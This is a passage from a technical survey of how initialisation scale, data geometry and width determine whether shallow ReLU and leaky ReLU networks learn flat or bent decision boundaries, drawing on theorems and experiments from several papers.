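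Only a small fraction of the neurons need to learn a useful direction, because their input and output weights grow together until these neurons dominate the network's output.

### Three clusters can give either outcome

G has both parts in the three-cluster problem of Vasudeva and colleagues. The parameter μ, which is unrelated to the label-weighted mean, sets the height of the two positive clusters, and ω sets how steeply the best boundary bends. Setting μ = 0.3 and ω = 2 gives the layout from the first section, with a quarter of the examples in each positive cluster, at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3), and half in the negative cluster, at (−0.375, 0). The standard deviation in each direction is σ.

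The Bayes rule predicts the positive class when

x₁ > −(σ²/0.6) ln cosh(0.3 x₂/σ²).

For σ = 0.1, this is the rounded V from the first section, whose arms lean about 27 degrees from the vertical. The label-weighted mean is (0.3, 0), so the linear part of G favours horizontal directions, which give a vertical boundary.

#### Without spread, some neurons stay on one cluster

First let σ = 0, so that each cluster is a single point. A positive neuron with direction (0.6, 0.8) points straight at the upper positive cluster. Its inner products with the three centres are 0.375 for the upper positive cluster, −0.105 for the lower one and −0.225 for the negative one, so it is active only on the upper cluster. That cluster pushes it further in the direction it already points, so its direction doesn't change. By symmetry, another positive neuron can stay at (0.6, −0.8). A positive neuron at (1, 0) also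 keeps its direction, because it is active on both positive clusters and their vertical pushes cancel. Negative neurons settle at (−1, 0).

Vasudeva and colleagues calculated what share of neurons ends up pointing in each direction under gradient descent from small weights. For ω = 2, about 35% of all neurons end at (1, 0), 50% at (−1, 0), and 7% at each of the two tilted directions. These shares depend on the first step being much longer than the starting weight vector, which lets some neurons jump over the region where they would have settled on one cluster. Direct calculation shows that with infinitely small steps, about 80% of the positive neurons would end up on a single cluster.

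The boundary now bends, but only slightly. With the shares above, each arm leans about 3 degrees from the vertical, compared with 27 degrees for the Bayes rule. The number of directions shows whether the boundary can bend, but how far it bends depends on the combined weight of the neurons in each direction.

#### With enough spread, they leave it

Now let σ = 0.1. For a neuron at (0.6, 0.8), the inner product with an example from the lower positive cluster has mean −0.105 and standard deviation 0.1, so the neuron is active on about 15% of that cluster. These examples pull it downwards, and as it turns, it becomes active on more of the cluster. The table shows this process for a positive neuron, computed with the average gradient over the whole distribution. Angles are measured from (1, 0).

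| Neuron's angle | Share of lower positive cluster on which it is active | Angle of the push |
|---|---|---|
| 53° | 15% | 44° |
| 44° | 32% | 35° |
| 37° | 50% | 25° |
| 20° | 86% | 6° |

The push always points closer to (1, 0) than the neuron does, so the neuron keeps turning until it points along (1, 0). The tilted directions are no longer peaks of G.

Vasudeva and colleagues state this as a theorem. Under gradient flow, every positive neuron converges to the direction (1, 0) and every negative neuron to (−1, 0), which makes the boundary the vertical axis. The assumptions are:

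- two input dimensions and equal spread in both;
- ω ≥ 2 and μ/σ ≥ 0.8;
- output weights fixed at +1 or −1;
- the population gradient, as if there were infinitely many training examples;
- the linear loss −y f(x) instead of the logistic loss.

Because the linear loss has a constant slope, it splits into one term per neuron throughout training, not only at the start. In effect, the theorem describes early alignment continued forever, and it doesn't require small initial weights. It doesn't cover what happens under logistic loss once some examples have a low loss and contribute little to the gradient.

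The theorem as printed also sets no lower limit on the spread σ, but direct calculation shows that it needs one. With σ = 0.02, a positive neuron at 45 degrees is active on only 0.4% of the lower cluster. The push on it points at 53 degrees, so it turns away from (1, 0) and settles near the upper cluster. For μ = 0.3 and ω = 2, the flat outcome requires σ above roughly 0.055. The proof contains an error where it uses a bell curve's value at the edge of an interval as an upper bound, although the curve is lowest there.

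The conclusion does hold at σ = 0.1, the value used in the researchers' simulation, where the neurons mostly lined up with (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The researchers also found a nearly straight boundary with 5,000 training examples and logistic loss, so neither infinite data nor the linear loss is essential. The cluster centres alone are not enough to predict the boundary. The class averages are the same at σ = 0.02 and σ = 0.1, but positive neurons can settle in three directions at σ = 0.02 and only one at σ = 0.1.

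### Why slab features barely affect the first steps

Shah and colleagues' experiments, in which networks used a single linear coordinate and ignored the banded ones, have a similar explanation. The researchers proved a theorem for a simplified dataset with three kinds of coordinate. The linear coordinate is 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. The slab coordinate is 0 for negative examples and either −1 or 1, with equal probability, for positive ones. The other d − 2 coordinates are Gaussian noise. Either the linear or the slab coordinate alone is enough to classify every example.

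The network has k ReLU neurons and fixed output weights of ±1/√k. It trains by minibatch gradient descent with hinge loss, from small random weights. After a constant number of steps, with high probability, the test error is close to zero, and every neuron has weights of approximately the following sizes:

- 2/√k on the linear coordinate;
- at most a constant times 1/(√(dk) log d) on the slab coordinate;
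- at most a constant times 1/(√k log d) on all the noise coordinates together.

The weight on the linear coordinate is about √d times the weight on the slab coordinate, ignoring logarithms. The slab weight has hardly changed from its starting value.

A neuron's starting weights are spread over many noise coordinates, so it is active on about half of the examples, almost regardless of label. The average push on a coordinate is therefore about half of its label-weighted mean, the average of y x. For the linear coordinate, y x is always 1, so the push is 0.5 (before multiplying by the output weight). For the slab coordinate, the positive examples at −1 and 1 cancel and the negative examples contribute nothing, so the push is zero.

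The push on the slab coordinate is close to zero but not exactly zero. If the neuron starts with a small weight w₂ on that coordinate, it is active slightly more often on one side of the middle band than on the other, which leaves a push of about 0.2 w₂/‖w‖. When d = 10,000, this is typically around 0.002, or 250 times weaker than the push on the linear coordinate.

In XOR data, an equally weak push is enough for learning, because no coordinate has a stronger one and the weak one grows exponentially. In the slab data, neurons align with the linear coordinate first. A positive neuron soon becomes active on all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. It then responds equally often to both sides of the slab coordinate, and the positive examples' slab values average zero, so the weak push along that coordinate disappears. A negative neuron becomes active only on negative examples,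 where the slab coordinate is always zero, so it gets no push either.

The theorem requires at least on the order of d² training examples, and each batch contains a constant fraction of them, so there is little SGD noise. By direct calculation, the weights above give outputs of magnitude about 1, where the hinge loss reaches zero, so the theorem describes training only up to roughly that point. With logistic loss, the weights would keep changing after that, and the proof does not show how.

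When the two classes are equally common, a coordinate's label-weighted mean is half the difference between its class averages. Comparing class averages is therefore a quick way to find the features that will dominate the first steps, at least when the input has many dimensions. A feature whose bands are symmetric around zero has equal class averages, however well it predicts the label.

### What holds for any dataset

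For ReLU, G is piecewise linear, however complicated the data are. Each training example divides the possible weight vectors into those that make the neuron active on that example and those that don't. Together, the examples cut the space of weights into wedge-shaped regions, which Maennel and colleagues call sectors. Within a sector, the same examples are active, so ∇G is constant. A sector has at most one direction in which a neuron can settle, and many have none. The number of sectors can grow like n^d, but in experiments far fewer had a settling direction.

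Maennel and colleagues used this structure to argue that, as the initial weights shrink to zero, gradient flow on a network of any width ends at one of finitely many functions that depend only on the data. They also tested the idea on regression, where the target value takes the place of the label, by training a network of 200 neurons on five points along a line with target values alternating between 1 and 0. From small initial weights, the network usually joined the points with straight segments, even though it could have fitted them with a far more complicated curve. From larger initial weights, it did produce a more complicated curve.

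Lyu and colleagues describe the proof as not entirely rigorous. Maennel and colleagues themselves point out that the limit of vanishing weights is too strict. If all the inputs lie inside the unit ball, each has an extra coordinate fixed at 1, and all the target values are positive, only one sector has a settling direction. The limiting network therefore behaves like a single neuron, which generally can't fit the data. In a real network with small but non-zero weights, some neurons are still turning when the loss begins to fall. The remaining errors then define a new G, and these neurons can line up with its peaks and troughs. Maennel and colleagues model this by adding one tiny neuron at a time and training to convergence each time.

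Tsoy and Konstantinov proved a result for general data, including data that no plane separates. Their proof uses a slightly smoothed ReLU and requires an odd number of input dimensions, a requirement they expect is only technical. In the limit of small initial weights, the neurons divide into two groups. The prominent neurons line up with the directions where |G| is largest overall, and the rest stay so small that their effect is negligible. The prominent directions do not depend on the width, and the number of neurons needed to find a particular one with probability 1 − δ grows only like log(1/δ). The alignment lasts until the weights are no longer small, if no training example is nearly perpendicular to a prominent direction.

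This result concerns only the largest values of |G|, while the earlier analysis considers all the peaks and troughs. This difference matters because growth is exponential when both layers train. In the three-cluster problem without spread, the values of |G| at (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) are in the ratio 10:6:5. By the time the neurons at (−1, 0) have grown 1,000-fold, those at (1, 0) have grown about 63-fold and those at (0.6, 0.8) about 32-fold. A neuron's contribution to the output is proportional to the square of its size, so the gaps in the output are even larger. At first, the network is close to a single negative neuron, and the neurons for the positive clusters become important only later. The theorem therefore identifies the directions that grow first, which may not be all the directions that shape the final boundary.

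Lyu and colleagues proved that adding three points to the data can make training end at a plane, and unequal growth also helps explain this result. One of the points is a positive example so far out along the normal to the plane that its term dominates G, and |G| is largest close to the normal. In the opposite direction, leaky ReLU multiplies this term by α, so negative neurons grow more slowly. The positive neurons dominate, and the network ends up equivalent to a single leaky ReLU neuron, which always has a flat boundary. The other two points are positive examples close to the plane and far apart, so a bent boundary could achieve a larger margin than the plane does.

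For their XOR clusters, Tsoy and Konstantinov followed the four directions to the end of training. They proved that a wide network converges to the same four directions as a four-neuron network with one neuron per cluster, assuming that the four-neuron network keeps its directions and its neurons become equal in size. They supported this assumption with simulations but did not prove it. If it holds, every other feature in the wide network becomes negligible relative to these four.

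The researchers looked for a similar loss of features in an 18-layer image network. They trained it on stacked pictures of ten digits and ten kinds of object, always pairing each digit with the same kind of object. They then froze the network at different stages and trained a linear classifier on its last-layer features to recognise the objects in randomly paired images. Accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with around 90% for a network trained on the object pictures alone. With light regularisation of the linear classifier, accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points between epochs 64 and 256. Without regularisation it did not fall, but the classifier needed much larger weights, which suggests that the object features had weakened but not disappeared. This fits the theory, although G describes two-layer networks and the experiment did not measure alignment directly.

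### Finding the directions in practice

For data with more than two dimensions, a short computation can replace the hand calculations. It starts with many random unit vectors, which play the role of neurons. It moves half of them uphill on G and half downhill, rescaling each to length 1 after every step, until they stop turning. It then groups the vectors that ended in nearly the same direction and records |G| for each group. No network is needed because neurons do not interact in this phase.

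If the uphill vectors all end in one direction and the downhill vectors all end in the opposite one, the early boundary will be flat. If there are several groups, the values of |G| show which group will grow first. The calculation should use individual training examples rather than class or cluster averages, because the spread within a cluster can remove a peak. It should also use the inputs as the network receives them, because subtracting the mean or appending a constant coordinate changes G.

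The prediction is most reliable if outputs are still small when the neurons finish turning. Once the outputs grow, examples with a low loss contribute less, and G no longer describes the push on each neuron. Replacing the factor of 1/2 in each example's term with the current slope of its loss, 1/(1 + e^q), updates the calculation. New peaks or troughs would show where neurons that are still small could turn next, and whether a boundary that started flat is likely to bend.

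## Choosing the initialisation scale

Neurons turn towards the peaks and troughs of G only while the network's outputs are small, and the initialisation scale determines how long the outputs stay small. With small starting weights, the neurons can finish turning before the outputs grow, which gives a flat boundary if the data favour two opposite directions. The network can fit the training set before its neurons have turned much if the starting weights are large, and the boundary can then keep bends from the random initialisation.

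### How the starting size sets the leftover angle

On symmetric data, the part of a neuron's weight vector along the label-weighted mean μ grows exponentially during early alignment, while the part at right angles to μ stays constant. When the outputs stop being small, the angle between the neuron and the line through μ is therefore

leftover angle = arctan(b/A),

where b is the starting size of the part across μ and A is the size that the part along μ has reached.

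For a network of 100 neurons, A = 0.1 is a reasonable value. If the output weights are also about 0.1, the 50 or so positive neurons together give an output of about 0.5 on an input of length 1 in the direction of μ. At A = 0.1, a neuron that started with b = 0.001 is 0.6 degrees from the line, while one that started with b = 0.05 is still 27 degrees away.

Lyu and colleagues make this precise in a lemma. For a small number ρ, if no neuron starts larger than ρ³/√m, the approximation holds until the neurons reach a size of about ρ/√m. With ρ = 0.1, the neurons grow about a hundredfold, which again leaves an angle of roughly 0.6 degrees. The theorem built on this lemma requires a sufficiently small initialisation scale but gives no numerical threshold, and the threshold can depend on the random draw of the weights.

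Using a smaller initialisation adds little training time in a two-layer network, because the weights grow exponentially. In the four-point symmetric dataset from the previous section, with α = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.01, they take about 930 steps to grow from 0.001 to 0.1. Making the starting size ten times smaller adds about 460 steps. The loss stays close to its initial value during this growth, which can look like a failure to train.

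When the leftover angle is large, the final boundary is no longer guaranteed to be flat, though it may still be, because neurons can keep turning later. Lyu and colleagues give an example of symmetric data where a network with a bent boundary also meets the conditions that any end point of gradient flow must satisfy. Their theorem rules out that end point only for small starting weights.

### From tight clusters to a flat boundary

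Real neurons never line up exactly, so it matters how much spread a flat boundary can tolerate. Sarussi and colleagues answered this for a leaky ReLU network with k neurons of output weight v and k of output weight −v. Let w̄ be the average weight vector of the positive neurons and ū that of the negative ones, and suppose that every neuron lies within a distance r of its group's average. Then the network's prediction is the sign of (w̄ − ū) · x for every input with

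|(w̄ − ū) · x| ≥ 2r‖x‖.

The network can therefore disagree with this linear classifier only on inputs whose angle to the plane is less than arcsin(2r/‖w̄ − ū‖). In the example above, suppose every neuron has reached 0.1 along μ or −μ and the components perpendicular to μ average out. Then ‖w̄ − ū‖ is 0.2 and r is about b, so the two can disagree only within about 0.6 degrees of the plane for b = 0.001 and about 30 degrees for b = 0.05.

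With r = 0, f(x) = vk[φ(w̄ · x) − φ(ū · x)]. Leaky ReLU is strictly increasing, so the boundary is exactly flat, as in the first section.

For r > 0, a short proof also uses the convexity of leaky ReLU. Suppose (w̄ − ū) · x > r‖x‖. By convexity, the positive neurons' average activation is at least φ(w̄ · x). No negative neuron's activation exceeds φ(ū · x + r‖x‖), which is less than φ(w̄ · x), so f(x) is positive. Swapping the two groups proves the other case. Since a gap of r‖x‖ is enough, the factor of 2 is unnecessary. The paper drops it when restating the theorem in terms of angles, although its own proof uses it.

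With plain ReLU, the result fails even for r = 0. In Sarussi and colleagues' example, w = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), so the boundary with leaky ReLU is the diagonal x₁ = x₂. With ReLU, the output is zero wherever both coordinates are negative. If zero counts as a negative prediction, the boundary follows the diagonal down to the origin and then runs down the vertical axis.

The theorem is conservative because it measures distances between neurons rather than angles. Neurons that point in the same direction but have different lengths give a flat boundary even when r is large.

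#### The experiments

Sarussi and colleagues trained a leaky ReLU network of 100 neurons on linearly separable data in two dimensions, drawing the starting weights from a Gaussian distribution. With a standard deviation of 0.001, the neurons formed two tight clusters and the boundary was straight. With a standard deviation of 30, the neurons did not cluster and the boundary was visibly bent. The researchers proved that SGD reaches an arbitrarily low training loss on separable data from any initialisation scale, so large starting weights do not prevent the network from fitting the data.

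They then applied the theorem to Gaussian data and to pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, such as 0 against 1 and 3 against 5. After each pass through the data, they computed r and counted the training and test points outside the region where the theorem guarantees agreement with a linear classifier. The fraction of such points quickly fell to zero when the initial weights were small, but not when they were large.

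The small-weight result is strong evidence of a nearly linear boundary, because the guarantee covered every point. The large-weight count does not show that the boundary bends, because both classifiers can still give the same answer for a point outside the guaranteed region. The two-dimensional plots do show a bend, but they compare scales that differ by a factor of 30,000, so they do not show where between them the change happens.

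### Large weights and the lazy regime

The product f = ab, with both weights starting at s, shows why large weights barely need to move. To raise the output by 1 from s = 30, each weight has to grow by only 0.017, or 0.06%. From s = 0.1, each has to grow tenfold.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, studied this effect for general models. They call training lazy if the model behaves throughout like its linear approximation around the starting weights. For squared loss, this happens when

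κ = ‖f₀ − y‖ · ‖D²f₀‖ / ‖Df₀‖²

is much smaller than 1. Here f₀ − y is the gap between the initial outputs and their targets, Df₀ is the derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights, and D²f₀ is the second derivative. For the product ab and a gap of 1, κ = 1/(2s²), which is about 0.0006 for s = 30 and 50 for s = 0.1. A small κ is sufficient for lazy training but not necessary.

A lazy network is linear in its weights, but it need not be linear in its inputs. For a two-layer network, the approximation is

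f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + sum over k of [a_k φ′(w_k · x)(Δw_k · x) + Δa_k φ(w_k · x)],

where a_k and w_k are the starting weights and Δ marks the changes during training. Each neuron contributes a function with a crease along the plane w_k · x = 0, which training leaves in place. With 100 neurons there are up to 100 fixed creases, and the boundary can bend wherever it crosses one.

The starting function f₀ can also bend the decision boundary, separately from any effect of lazy training. If f₀ is large and random, training corrects it where it misclassifies training points, but much of its shape can remain elsewhere. Direct calculation shows that a very wide ReLU or leaky ReLU network with no constant input, randomly oriented neurons and zero initial output learns a linear function on symmetric data, even when training is fully lazy. This is because each pair x and −x changes the network's output by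 an amount that, averaged over all the neurons, is linear in the input. Any bend on such data must therefore come from f₀ or from the finite number of neurons.

An experiment with large weights should therefore control for the starting function f₀. Chizat and colleagues do this by initialising the neurons in pairs, with equal w and opposite a, so that every output starts at exactly zero. Another method is to subtract f₀ from the output throughout training.

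#### Lazy training in practice

Chizat and colleagues compared the regimes on a regression task, training a ReLU network to reproduce the outputs of a smaller one with three neurons. In two dimensions, with 20 neurons and 15 training points, the neurons moved to the three correct directions when the initial weights were small. Large initial weights also gave nearly zero training error, but the neurons hardly moved. In 100 dimensions, with 50 neurons and 1,000 training points, the test error rose with the initialisation scale, then levelled off at the linear approximation's error. Large initial weights still gave a higher test error when training was stopped at the best moment.

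Here, the network learned a nonlinear rule when initialised with small weights but not with large ones, so increasing the initialisation scale does not always help a network learn a better nonlinear rule.

Results on photographs support this caution. Chizat and colleagues trained wide versions of two standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They made training lazy by multiplying the networks' output by ten million.

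| Network | Test accuracy, ordinary training | Test accuracy, lazy training |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 89.7% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 91.0% | 56.7% |

The lazy networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% accuracy on the training set, so overfitting was not the problem. The researchers attribute the low accuracy to poor conditioning of the linear approximation, which makes gradient descent very slow in some directions. A different lazy architecture, which other researchers designed to avoid this problem, reached 77.4%.

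### Between the two regimes

Researchers can follow the change from one regime to the other exactly in a diagonal linear network, in which each input coordinate has its own small set of weights. One version computes

f(x) = β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, with β_i = p_i² − q_i².

It shows how the initialisation scale changes which of several equally good solutions gradient flow selects, but it cannot show when a boundary bends, because its own boundary is always flat.

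Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analysed networks of this kind. Suppose every p_i and q_i starts at s. Gradient flow multiplies p_i by some factor and divides q_i by the same factor, which gives

β_i = 2s² sinh(z_i),

where the vector z is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If s is large, z stays small, sinh(z) is close to z, and β is itself nearly a weighted sum of the training inputs. This gives the solution with the smallest sum of squares. If s is tiny, z has to be large, and sinh grows exponentially. A coordinate with a slightly larger z then gets a much larger β, and the solution approaches the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to use few coordinates.

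For example, take a single training input (2, 1) with target 2. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is (0.8, 0.4), and the one with the smallest sum of absolute values is (1, 0). Solving the equation above gives the following results.

| Starting size s | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

The change is gradual, and most of it happens between scales of 1 and 0.1. Woodworth and colleagues also observed the transition in experiments with matrix factorisation and nonlinear networks.

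For classification, Moroshko and colleagues showed in 2020 that the outcome depends on both the initialisation scale and how far training has reduced the loss. With logistic loss the coefficients keep growing, so even a large starting scale eventually becomes small in comparison. But this can take impractically long. By the formula above, the change begins when the coefficients reach about 2s². For s = 10 this is 200, and on inputs of ordinary size the loss would by then be around 10⁻⁸⁷.

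#### What the 2026 results add

*Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the small-weight result to deeper networks, where each β_i is a product of three or more weights. As the starting weights shrink to zero, the coordinates become active one at a time. Gradient flow ends at the solution with the smallest weighted sum of absolute values, where each coordinate has its own coefficient.

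In deep networks, these costs depend on the relative sizes of the starting weights, no matter how small the weights are overall. With three layers, doubling all of one coordinate's starting weights halves its cost, which makes the network more likely to use it. In the two-layer version, the costs do not depend on the random starting weights.

Small starting weights also delay learning more in deeper networks. With three layers, the time before a coordinate becomes active is proportional to 1/s, so making the starting weights ten times smaller makes the wait ten times longer. In two-layer networks, the same reduction only adds a fixed amount of time.

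Large starting weights can come from earlier training as well as from a random draw. Xiao and Jia (2026), in *Ideal Paths for Approximating Logistic Gradient Descent Trajectories at Large Initialization*, studied this case for linear classifiers with starting weights of size R. At first, every misclassified example contributes to the gradient at almost full strength, while examples that are already clearly correct contribute almost nothing. This phase takes a number of steps proportional to R. Once all the examples are classified correctly, those with the smallest margins dominate the gradient.

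Partway through training, the loss on separate evaluation data can rise to a level proportional to R, even if it is close to zero at the start and end. In one of their examples, it peaks at about R/25. With large initial weights, such a rise is therefore not a reliable sign that the final classifier will be poor.

### What counts as small

A standard deviation for the initial weights, such as 0.001, means little without the width, the output scaling and the loss. For example, a two-layer network's output grows with the square of its weights, so multiplying the output by c is equivalent to multiplying all the initial weights by √c and adjusting the learning rate to match.

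Many theoretical papers use such a factor and let it depend on the width m. Two common choices are 1/m and 1/√m, with starting weights whose size does not depend on m. For 10,000 neurons, these are equivalent to multiplying the starting weights by 0.01 and 0.1. Chizat and colleagues showed that, for smooth activations and random weights whose contributions average to zero, κ is at most of order

1/√m + 1/(mc).

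With c = 1/√m and 10,000 neurons, this is about 0.02, so training is lazy. With c = 1/m, the second term stays at 1 however wide the network is, and the neurons can keep changing direction. In their 100-dimensional regression task, test error at large widths was close to zero with c = 1/m but high with c = 1/√m.

Standard initialisation gives each weight a variance of about one over the number of inputs to its layer. In a two-layer network with m hidden neurons, w_k then has length about 1 and a_k has size about 1/√m. The initial output is moderate only because the neurons' contributions have random signs and mostly cancel. If the neurons' changes all push the output in the same direction, each neuron needs to change by only about 1/√m of its size to move the output by 1. That is 10% for 100 neurons and 1% for 10,000. Training from standard initialisation therefore gets closer to the lazy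 regime as the width grows. Chizat and colleagues stress that the networks that perform well in practice are still far from that limit.

Standard scales are thus much larger than the theorems about small weights assume. Lyu and colleagues, for example, started their experiment at a thousandth of a common scale. But a network can also learn a nearly linear rule from weights initialised at a standard scale. This happened on Shah and colleagues' banded dataset, and making the scale ten times larger or smaller did not change the result.

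The loss also matters because it determines how large the outputs have to become. Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart (2023) point out in *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning* that multiplying the output by c under hinge loss is equivalent to lowering the required margin from 1 to 1/c. A network that only has to reach an output of 0.001 can do so with tiny weight changes, even from moderate starting weights.

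#### Measuring the regime and adjusting the learning rate

The regime is easier to measure than to infer from the scale. Sclocchi and colleagues use the relative weight change, ‖w_end − w_start‖/‖w_start‖, which is far below 1 in lazy training. Chizat and colleagues use the share of ReLU activations that are on for the same inputs before and after training. A share close to 100% is a strong sign of lazy training, and it was 100% in the lazy image networks above. Neither measurement describes the shape of the boundary, so a sweep over scales should also include one of the earlier tests of linearity.

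The sweep should also adjust the learning rate, because a single fixed rate could be too high for some scales and make those runs diverge. In experiments by Sclocchi and colleagues, the largest stable learning rate outside the lazy regime fell as the output multiplier decreased. For a network with five hidden layers, it was proportional to the multiplier to the power 2/3, so a tenfold reduction in the multiplier lowered it by a factor of about 4.6.

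Sclocchi and colleagues also found that increasing SGD noise can take a network out of the lazy regime, but that this is not equivalent to reducing the initialisation scale. In one image task with 1,024 training examples, increasing the noise raised a lazily trained network's test error, while reducing the multiplier lowered it.

### How long deep networks retain the starting scale

Most of the theory above uses gradient flow. In real training, batch noise, finite steps and weight decay can erase the influence of the starting weights, as Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 from 25 initialisation scales between 0.1 and 2.5, with ten random seeds for each configuration. They measured the remaining influence of initialisation by the difference between the best and worst average test accuracy across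 the scales.

With plain SGD, a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 128, a nine-layer network fitted more than 99.5% of the training examples at every initialisation scale, but its test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300 barely changed the spread in test accuracy across scales. With Adam under the same conditions, the spread was only 4.3 points.

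These networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs within each layer, so the result does not transfer directly to two-layer networks. Multiplying the weights before a normalisation step by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but by direct calculation their direction then changes 100 times more slowly under SGD. Under Adam, whose step size does not shrink with the gradient, it changes only about 10 times more slowly. This may explain part of the difference between the optimisers.

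Changing the SGD settings reduced the spread, as the table shows. Here, L2 regularisation means a penalty on the sum of squared weights.

| SGD settings | Spread, batch size 16 | Spread, batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 points | 26.5 points |
| Learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 points | 23.8 points |
| Learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 points | 8.1 points |
| Learning rate 0.01, L2 strength 0.01 | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |

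A model with two weights shows why longer training alone may not remove the effect of initialisation. Suppose gradient flow fits ab = 1 with squared loss. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, so weights that start at (3, 0) end near (3.02, 0.33), while two tiny equal weights end near (1, 1). Both solutions fit perfectly, so further training does not bring them closer together. An L2 penalty shrinks a² − b² exponentially. Finite noisy steps also change it, but much more slowly when the learning rate is low.

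Das and colleagues use this model to estimate how quickly training removes the effect of a deep network's initial scale. For plain SGD, the relevant quantity is the sum of the squared learning rates over all steps, divided by the batch size. For L2 regularisation, it is the penalty strength times the sum of the learning rates. At a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01, a value of 0.94 for the second quantity still left a spread of 17.4 points, while 4.7 reduced it to less than 1 point. The researchers use these quantities as a guide and do not claim a theorem about deep networks.

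With a standard training recipe (a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation), the spread fell to 0.0 points and test accuracy reached 94.2%. Das and colleagues measured accuracy, not the shape of the boundary, but if training removes the effect of the starting scale this completely, changing the scale is unlikely to give much control over how linear the boundary is. The scale is more likely to matter with low learning rates, large batches and no weight decay, which are also the conditions closest to gradient flow.

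## What width and input dimension change

A wide network can represent a more intricate boundary than a narrow one, but training may not produce one. If the neurons align early, a network of any width follows almost the same training path as a network with two neurons, whose boundary is flat. High-dimensional inputs can also produce a nearly linear boundary through a separate mechanism, which works even when the initial weights are large and the neurons hardly change direction.

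### How a wide network follows a two-neuron one

Lyu and colleagues make the first point with a short algebraic argument. When early alignment ends on symmetric data, the positive neurons all point in one direction and the negative neurons in the opposite one. Each output weight has grown to about the length of its neuron's weight vector. The positive neurons therefore differ only in size. Each has the form w_k = c_k w and a_k = c_k a, where c_k is positive and the pair (a, w) is the same for all of them. We can choose the length of w so that the squares c_k² add up to 1.

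For leaky ReLU, φ(cz) = cφ(z) whenever c is positive. The combined output of the positive neurons is therefore

(sum of c_k²) · a φ(w · x) = a φ(w · x),

which is the output of a single neuron. For example, three neurons with c = 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3 supply 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9 of it.

The neurons also stay aligned. Let s_i = 1/(1 + e^(q_i)) be the size of the loss's slope on example i. Gradient flow gives

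dw_k/dt = (a_k/n) [s_1 y_1 φ′(w_k · x_1) x_1 + … + s_n y_n φ′(w_k · x_n) x_n]

da_k/dt = (1/n) [s_1 y_1 φ(w_k · x_1) + … + s_n y_n φ(w_k · x_n)].

The slope φ′ depends only on the sign of w_k · x_i, which is the same for every positive neuron. The factors s_i depend only on the network's output, which equals the merged network's output. Both right-hand sides are therefore c_k times what they would be for the single neuron (a, w), so each neuron remains a scaled copy of it. The same holds for the negative neurons, so the whole network exactly follows the path of a two-neuron network.

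This algebra doesn't require symmetric or separable data. If the neurons gather in four directions, as on XOR data, the wide network follows a four-neuron network instead. By direct calculation, the argument also holds for finite steps and random batches, but not for Adam. Adam removes the factor c_k from each step, so short neurons turn faster than long ones and the group can spread out.

Neurons in a real network are only approximately aligned. Lyu and colleagues proved that, at any fixed time after alignment, the wide network approaches the two-neuron path as the starting weights shrink to zero. This result does not cover the end of training, so they also showed that once the weights are large and close enough to a direction that locally maximises the normalised margin, gradient flow stays close to that direction and ends with the same margin.

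### Where extra neurons could still matter

The proof fixes the width m and then makes the starting weights small enough for the theorem to hold. The threshold it uses shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m, so the theorem may no longer apply if a network is widened without reducing its starting weights.

Infinitely wide networks may also behave differently. Morwani and colleagues use a 2020 result by Chizat and Bach, which shows that if gradient flow converges for an infinitely wide ReLU network in the rich regime, and some technical conditions hold, it reaches the largest normalised margin possible for such networks. In the datasets to which Lyu and colleagues added three points, no plane has the largest margin, yet networks of any fixed width end at a plane if their starting weights are small enough. The two results do not contradict each other, because they use different activations and take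 their limits in a different order. Together they suggest that adding enough neurons could make the boundary nonlinear. But the number needed may be impractical, since the known extension to finite networks requires a width exponential in the input dimension, as Lyu and colleagues note. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, 2,000 neurons were far from enough to change the outcome.

### Why lazy networks become linear in high dimensions

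In the lazy regime, where the weights barely move, the change in the network's output during training has the form

f(x) = β_1 K(x, x_1) + … + β_n K(x, x_n).

The kernel K(x, x′) measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the output at x, and training sets the coefficients β_i. For a very wide two-layer ReLU network and inputs of length √d, the formula that Morwani and colleagues use is proportional to

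k(u) = (1/π) [2u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)], where u = x · x′/d.

Expanding this around u = 0 gives

k(u) ≈ 0.318 + u + 0.477u² + 0.066u⁴.

Random inputs in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so u is typically about 1/√d in size. For d = 10,000, u is about 0.01, which makes the linear term about 0.01 and the quadratic term about 0.00005.

The expansion is poor when x and x′ are the same input. Then u = 1 and k = 2, whereas the constant and linear terms add up to only 1.318. The kernel matrix on the training set is therefore close to that of a linear model, plus 0.682 on the diagonal. The diagonal part lets the network fit each training label separately, but it has almost no effect on a new input, where

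f(x) ≈ 0.318 (β_1 + … + β_n) + (1/d)(β_1 x_1 + … + β_n x_n) · x.

This is a linear function plus a constant. The network can fit every training label, even if the labels follow a nonlinear rule, and still have a nearly flat boundary on new inputs.

Comparing single entries is not enough, because many small quadratic terms could add up. Suppose the network fits 10,000 random labels exactly, with squared loss and d = 10,000. By direct calculation, the linear part of the output on a new input is typically about 0.5, and the quadratic remainder is about 0.006. Dropping the remainder would change the predicted class on about 0.4% of inputs.

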